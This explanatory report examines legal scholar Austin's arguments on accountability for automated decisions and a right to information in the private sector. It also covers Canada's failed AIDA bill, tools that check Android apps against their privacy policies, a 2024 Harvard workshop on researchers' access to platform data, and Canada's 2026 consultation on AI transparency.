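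A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they have enough time, information and authority to overturn the result. The bank in the illustration could employ one reviewer to confirm 400 refusals a day, which would leave just over a minute for each in an eight-hour day. One reviewer at head office would not replace 50 officers who knew their towns. If the refusals turned out to be discriminatory, the bank could point to the reviewer's signature, even though the reviewer had neither the time to examine the cases nor the power to change the rule.

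Postema could reply that accountability still needs identifiable people. If everyone blames "the system", the executives who bought the software can avoid blame, just as Steinbeck's agents did by pointing to the bank. Fining the bank may not be enough, since its shareholders bear the cost while a manager who ignored warnings keeps their job. This is a good reason to keep individual responsibility, which Austin does not propose to abolish; she wants to change the structures as well. But she gives no rule for dividing responsibility between an organisation and the people in it. One possible rule, based on the illustration, is that blame should fall on those who chose the system and could have changed it.

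Austin also mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's suggestion that generative AI is a new form of agency, one without intelligence. She says only that the law might need to recognise it. If the law did, Postema's worry would become more pressing, because companies would have one more agent to blame.

### How far this is an argument about democracy

Austin's essay focuses more on accountability than on elections or parliaments. She discusses democratic oversight mainly when describing the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal for public trusts, which would manage data for the public and be accountable to both democratic bodies and courts. The publics she wants to involve may cross political boundaries, so no single parliament represents them. She also thinks countries that disagree about particular rules could still agree that the digital world should be subject to the rule of law.

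Her letter to Ontario with Gillian Hadfield, the institute's first director, came closer to a statement about democracy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute quoted them as seeing an opportunity to "improve the democratic quality of data governance". But the letter was about data, and Austin is not known to have described AI regulation as a matter for democratic institutions in any interview, talk or testimony. That description is inferred from her writings. They support the view that people subject to automated power should help hold it to account and shape its norms, but she does not go as far as saying in them that legislatures should decide which AI systems companies may build.

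Hadfield told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023 that companies already govern AI internally, which is "not democratic", and that the question of who decides what to build belongs in democratic institutions. She was impatient with codes of ethics and wanted binding rules, starting with national registries so that governments would know who is building powerful models. She pointed out that countries already register cars because cars are dangerous.

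The institute's policy staff made a similar argument in *Democracy Rewired*, a series of essays that does not list Austin as an author. In the first essay, David Baldridge argues that democratic governments are struggling to regulate AI because most of the expertise is in private companies and legislation moves more slowly than the technology. If governments fail, he expects the industry to write its own rules and authoritarian states to gain influence. *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, also from the institute, adds that rules written by industry can later become the basis for public law, even though no democratic body considered them first.

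The third essay, by Alicia Demanuele, Maggie Arai and Monique Crichlow, is closer to Austin's concerns. They argue that petitions and public campaigns give advocacy groups little leverage over technology companies, so democracies may need new ways for people to participate. They see AI as part of the answer, as in vTaiwan, a public consultation platform that uses a tool called Pol.is to group similar opinions and show opposing camps where they agree. Austin's essay treats automation mainly as something that reduces participation, but vTaiwan shows that automation can also increase it.

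### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada tried to regulate AI through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the federal government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, alongside the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Hadfield, speaking for herself, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that Parliament should pass AIDA "as soon as possible". The draft dealt only with harm to individuals, and she wanted it to also cover dangers to society as a whole, such as election interference and financial instability. She also proposed a compulsory registry of large models.

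More than 500 days had passed since the bill was introduced, and ChatGPT had come out in that time. Hadfield therefore preferred the first draft, which set broad terms and left the details to regulations, over the minister's later plan to put more details in the statute. To make up for slow regulations, she suggested government-licensed private regulators and temporary guidelines that would protect companies from legal action if they complied.

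This does not fit easily with her view that democratic institutions should make the decisions. Parliament would set the outline, but officials and private firms would decide much of what AI companies may do. Such delegation is common and may be the only way to keep up with the technology. By the standard Austin takes from Postema, it would be acceptable only if the licensed regulators answered to the people affected by AI as well as to the companies they supervised.

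In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) found the process behind AIDA undemocratic. The government held no public consultation before it introduced the bill. It later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on C-27, only nine of them with civil society. The department that drafted AIDA was also responsible for promoting Canadian industry. Its minister would have appointed the new AI and Data Commissioner and decided which powers the commissioner received.

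AIDA died on January 6, 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all pending bills. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that flaws in the bill and its drafting led to criticism and delays, which left it unfinished by then. Baldridge emphasizes how slow lawmaking is and says that generative AI had quickly made much of the bill obsolete. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that consults too little at the start may spend longer answering objections later. But prorogation also ended bills that had no such history, so wider consultation might not have saved AIDA.

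Austin has no known position on AIDA. She came closest in a 2022 commentary with John Borrows, a Toronto professor of Indigenous law. In *The Digital Charter Implementation Act ignores Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Borrows and Austin criticised the whole of Bill C-27 for its lack of serious consultation with Indigenous communities, but every provision they examined came from the privacy part. They objected that one provision would have let organisations disclose de-identified data for "socially beneficial purposes" without asking the Indigenous community concerned, and that the privacy part treated some Indigenous governments like banks and telecom companies.

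Austin's other commentary on the bill, written with David Lie and two computer scientists, was also about privacy. One of the computer scientists, Nicolas Papernot, later gave MPs his own view that AIDA also relied too heavily on de-identification, according to openparliament.ca. Arai wrote the Schwartz Reisman Institute's overview of the bill, including the AI part, according to the institute's *What's Happening*.

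After AIDA died, Canada's new minister for AI signalled a shift from regulation towards economic benefits. In February 2026, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics was still studying how to regulate AI (*Evidence*, 2026). The government has since held a consultation on AI transparency, and the University of Toronto's *Democratic resilience* reports that the institute submitted nine recommendations in September. The institute argued that disclosure will not earn trust unless it reaches somebody with the power to respond.

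## The right to information and the transparency of AI

Outsiders can hold an organisation to account only if they can find out what it is doing. In its traditional form, the right to information is a legal right to obtain government records. Under Canada's Access to Information Act, anyone in the country can ask a federal department for a record without giving a reason. The department must release it unless an exemption applies, for instance to protect national security or someone's privacy, and the requester can challenge a refusal before an independent commissioner.

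Right-to-information laws seldom cover companies. Calland, in *Non-State Actors & Multilateral Actors*, observed that these laws had spread while public power was shifting towards the private sector. South Africa's access law of 2000 is a rare exception because it also covers private bodies, but only when a requester needs the record to exercise or protect a right.

### Extending the right to companies

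In December 2023, during her year at Harvard, Austin argued for a right to information in the private sector. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Right to Information in the Private Sector* quotes her as writing that law, policy and technology should make the digital world "independently knowable and interrogated", and that the ability to know and interrogate it should be "equitably distributed".

A traditional information request usually covers only existing records, so an organisation can defeat it by not keeping them. Austin's version would also require companies to build systems that outsiders can examine. "Independently" means that the public should not have to rely on a company's description of itself. Equitable distribution would rule out a system that only a few rich universities could use.

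Privacy statutes already let people see their own data, and some laws entitle them to an explanation of an automated decision, but these rights are not enough to show how a system treats different groups. Suppose a recruitment site shows an advertisement for an engineering job to 8% of its male users and 4% of its female users. A woman who requests her data receives her employment history and a list of her clicks. If she asks why she never saw the advertisement, the company may tell her that she rarely clicked on similar ones. Both answers could be accurate, yet neither would reveal that men were twice as likely to see it. To discover that, someone would have to compare many users or test the site with invented profiles.

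### Hidden data flows

In the last part of her 2024 essay on digital power, Austin explains why she thinks the law needs new tools for this. Gerald Postema, whose book she was discussing, had focused on algorithmic transparency, or how a system reaches its results. Austin considers that important but fairly specific. She sees a more systemic problem in data flows, or who passes data to whom, because the public and regulators cannot see these flows and so cannot check them.

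Police requests to phone companies are one example. The public may learn of the practice if a defendant challenges it in court or a regulator audits it. Some companies also publish "transparency reports" with the number of requests they received. Austin calls this weak transparency, since the companies compile the reports themselves and include only totals.

Third parties, which Austin and Hadfield raise as a concern in their letter to Ontario, make the problem worse. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, obtained Facebook data through a personality app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people installed the app, but it also collected their friends' data, so it reached up to 87 million users. Kogan then gave data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, although Facebook's rules prohibited commercial use. According to Austin, Facebook learned of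 this from an article in the *Guardian*.

British, American and Canadian regulators concluded that Facebook had not obtained proper consent and had done too little to make app developers follow its rules. The Canadian regulators reasoned that only Facebook could see which apps received which data and when. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to make developers certify their compliance and to check on them itself, partly through automated scans. Austin concludes that contracts are no longer enough and that regulators need software that reads an organisation's policies and helps auditors compare them with its practices.

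Austin is not satisfied with the regulators' solution because it makes Facebook the supervisor and leaves everyone else uninformed. The tools are also hard to build, so the law may have to require companies to design their systems for auditing. She also worries about whether automated enforcement still counts as legal accountability, and she answers this by comparing AI to the police.

### Checking apps against their policies

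In *Automating Accountability?* (2021), Lie, Austin, Peter Yi Ping Sun and Wenjun Qiu examined such a tool for Android apps. The article belongs to the same line of work as AppTrans, the project that compared apps' privacy policies with their code. For example, if a weather app's policy mentions only location but an advertising component also collects an identifier for the phone, the comparison flags the identifier.

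Lie (2022), in *Article on Automating Accountability posted*, recalled that the team had started with the more modest aim of helping people cope with privacy policies that were too numerous and too hard to read. The team did not expect to find that many apps broke their own policies. Many developers had apparently misunderstood, or never read, the privacy terms of the third-party code in their apps. Lie therefore thought developers needed the tool as much as consumers did, and that regulators and companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook might use it to enforce their rules. Austin's later warning about leaving enforcement to the largest companies applies to such companies' use of the tool.

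Such a tool is better for choosing which apps to investigate than for proving a violation. Suppose it classifies 90% of apps correctly, compliant or not. If 600 of 1,000 apps break their policies, it correctly flags 540 and wrongly flags 40, so about 7% of its flags are wrong. If only 50 break their policies, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong. It is therefore more important for a regulator to have people check the results when violations are rare.

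Even a correct match shows only that the policy is accurate. A developer could pass by writing that the app "may share any data with partners", which would tell users almost nothing. The check can detect that an app sends data to a company, but not what the company does with the data afterwards, so it would not have caught Kogan's transfer to Cambridge Analytica. In *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025) consider existing legal and technical mechanisms inadequate for holding third parties to account and propose an approach based on tracing the data.

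### The Harvard workshop

On May 2, 2024, Austin co-organised a one-day public workshop at Harvard on access to information, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Platforms and the Right to Information* (2024). SRI hosted it with Harvard's Institute for Rebooting Social Media. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Platforms and the right to information*, her co-organiser was Nadah Feteih, who had worked on privacy as a software engineer at Meta.

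Austin moderated the first session, on social media research. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Information about our world* reports that Jeff Hall of the University of Kansas said more than 90% of studies rely on people's own estimates of their social media use, which are notoriously unreliable. Hall saw very little evidence that social media directly cause depression in young people, but said that companies afraid of lawsuits had stopped releasing the data needed to study the question. He wanted detailed records that follow people over time. Users could donate them, companies could supply them through a software interface, or researchers could install tracking software on volunteers' phones.

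Swati Srivastava of Purdue University, who studies platforms as "the governors of our lives", has sought access to their internal communications and organisational structures. This information could show what a platform's managers knew and why they made their decisions, whereas the records Hall sought could show what the platform does to its users. Srivastava's request is closer than Hall's to traditional freedom of information, which also covers a government department's internal correspondence.

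The second session, led by Lie, was about how to provide access. Becca Ricks of the Mozilla Foundation, which builds browser extensions for researchers, and Hilary Ross, who had designed an access programme at Twitter, both said that platforms were voluntarily sharing less than before. Delara Derakhshani of the Data Transfer Initiative wanted under-represented communities as well as researchers to help with the design. In the first session, Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology had already given examples of this decline: Twitter, by then called X, charged high prices for its data, and Meta was closing CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. Nicholas compared platforms with drug companies, which resisted sharing clinical trial results until stronger laws made them share more. The comparison supports Austin's case for a right, because a company can withdraw voluntary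 access just when researchers start to find something embarrassing.

In the last session, moderated by Elettra Bietti of Northeastern University, the speakers disagreed about whether to start from rights. Ulises Mejias of SUNY Oswego described data extraction as a new form of colonialism, doubted that the language of rights suited it, and raised the possibility of nationalising data as Mexico had nationalised oil. Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago argued for public trusts instead, and cited Barcelona as a city that requires companies to share data for public services. Mejias did not think cities were strong enough to stand up to Facebook or Google.

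### Three access laws

Austin opened the workshop by comparing a European law with American and Canadian proposals. She considered Canada's model the least effective.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of the three in force. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

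In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would have let the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply data for them. The Senate bill that the workshop discussed lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Canada's Online Harms Act would have created a commission with the power to accredit researchers and order platforms to give them data. The bill died in the same month as AIDA. Taylor Owen, a member of the federal AI task force, later recommended reviving an amended version that would also help to govern AI (Owen, in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*). The government has since introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. In July, the Government of Canada (2026) described it as a proposal to protect children, make platforms more accountable and address harmful content. The government said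 the bill would place duties on some chatbots as well as social media, but did not mention access for researchers.

Austin told the workshop that the reasons for access were changing. Freedom of information laws treat information as a public resource, so a requester does not have to justify the request. Under the European law, a researcher must show that the project serves an approved purpose. Access on those terms is easier to defend against a company's objections, but it is narrower than a right to know how the digital world works. The European law also does not cover many AI companies, because a developer that sells a model to other businesses may run neither a large platform nor a search engine.

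### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Cambridge Analytica also supports the case against opening company data, since Kogan was a university researcher whom Facebook had allowed to collect the data. Nicholas warned that a central store of platform data could become "a honeypot for law enforcement". Lie said platforms can easily gather and analyse data, but removing private information is difficult and risky. He thought regulators were demanding privacy methods that were not technically feasible.

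The safe sharing site that Austin and Lie proposed in 2019 would meet much of this objection, because researchers would have no copy of the data to pass on. It would suit a comparison of how often men and women see a job advertisement, but it would be of little use to Srivastava, who would need to read internal messages that name employees.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping some secrets. A competitor could copy a ranking formula, and a spammer could exploit it. Under the European law, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way to provide the data or something equivalent. That seems the right balance, because protecting a trade secret can then change the form of access without ending it. Some research avoids the problem because anyone can analyse an app on their own phone, as the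 Toronto team did. An AI model that runs on a company's servers is harder to study without cooperation, because the company decides who may use it and how often.

Vetting is meant to prevent misuse of data like Kogan's, but Srivastava feared that it would also limit which questions researchers could ask. Under the European law, regulators decide who gets access, so a platform cannot simply reject its critics, but a government could still discourage research that embarrasses it. Strict vetting also conflicts with Austin's demand for equitable distribution, since a local newspaper or tenants' association may not be affiliated with a research organisation. A fairer rule would require stricter checks for riskier data, so that anyone could obtain totals that are safe to release, but only vetted researchers could work with individual records.

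### Canada's consultation on AI transparency

From July 23 to September 23, 2026, the Canadian government asked the public how to make AI more transparent. It proposed five areas for possible action: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, publishing information about how systems work and where they fail, tracking serious incidents, and tracking what AI agents do.

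*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), a Government of Canada discussion paper, distinguishes the needs of different audiences. A customer may need to know that a chatbot is not a person, and a worker may need to know how to contest a score. Researchers and civil society groups may need aggregate data on where companies use AI and what harms are emerging. This last need is closest to Austin's right to information. *Enhancing trust* also notes that several organisations may contribute to one AI product while seeing little of one another's work, much as app developers include advertising code they do not understand.

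Much of the debate was about what companies themselves should disclose. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* favoured rules proportionate to risk over labels on every use of AI. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) proposed a separate statute that would require companies to disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data and, every year, the demands they receive from governments and police for users' data. He argued that Bill C-36, the new privacy bill, was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. Compulsory annual reports would stop companies from choosing whether to report police demands, but Austin's objection to today's voluntary reports would still apply if the new reports contained only totals.

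The Schwartz Reisman Institute's submission, which makes nine recommendations, treats transparency as "information infrastructure". The institute said that it drew on the work of 20 affiliated researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. The announcement does not name them, and Austin is not known to be one of them. The submission's phrase and her 2023 argument both treat the ability to obtain information as something to build in advance, but this similarity is not evidence that she influenced the submission. Her standard, that AI systems be independently knowable, is also more specific than the phrase. A public database of AI incidents would be information infrastructure even if companies chose every entry, but it would make their systems independently knowable only if outsiders could check what the companies had left out.
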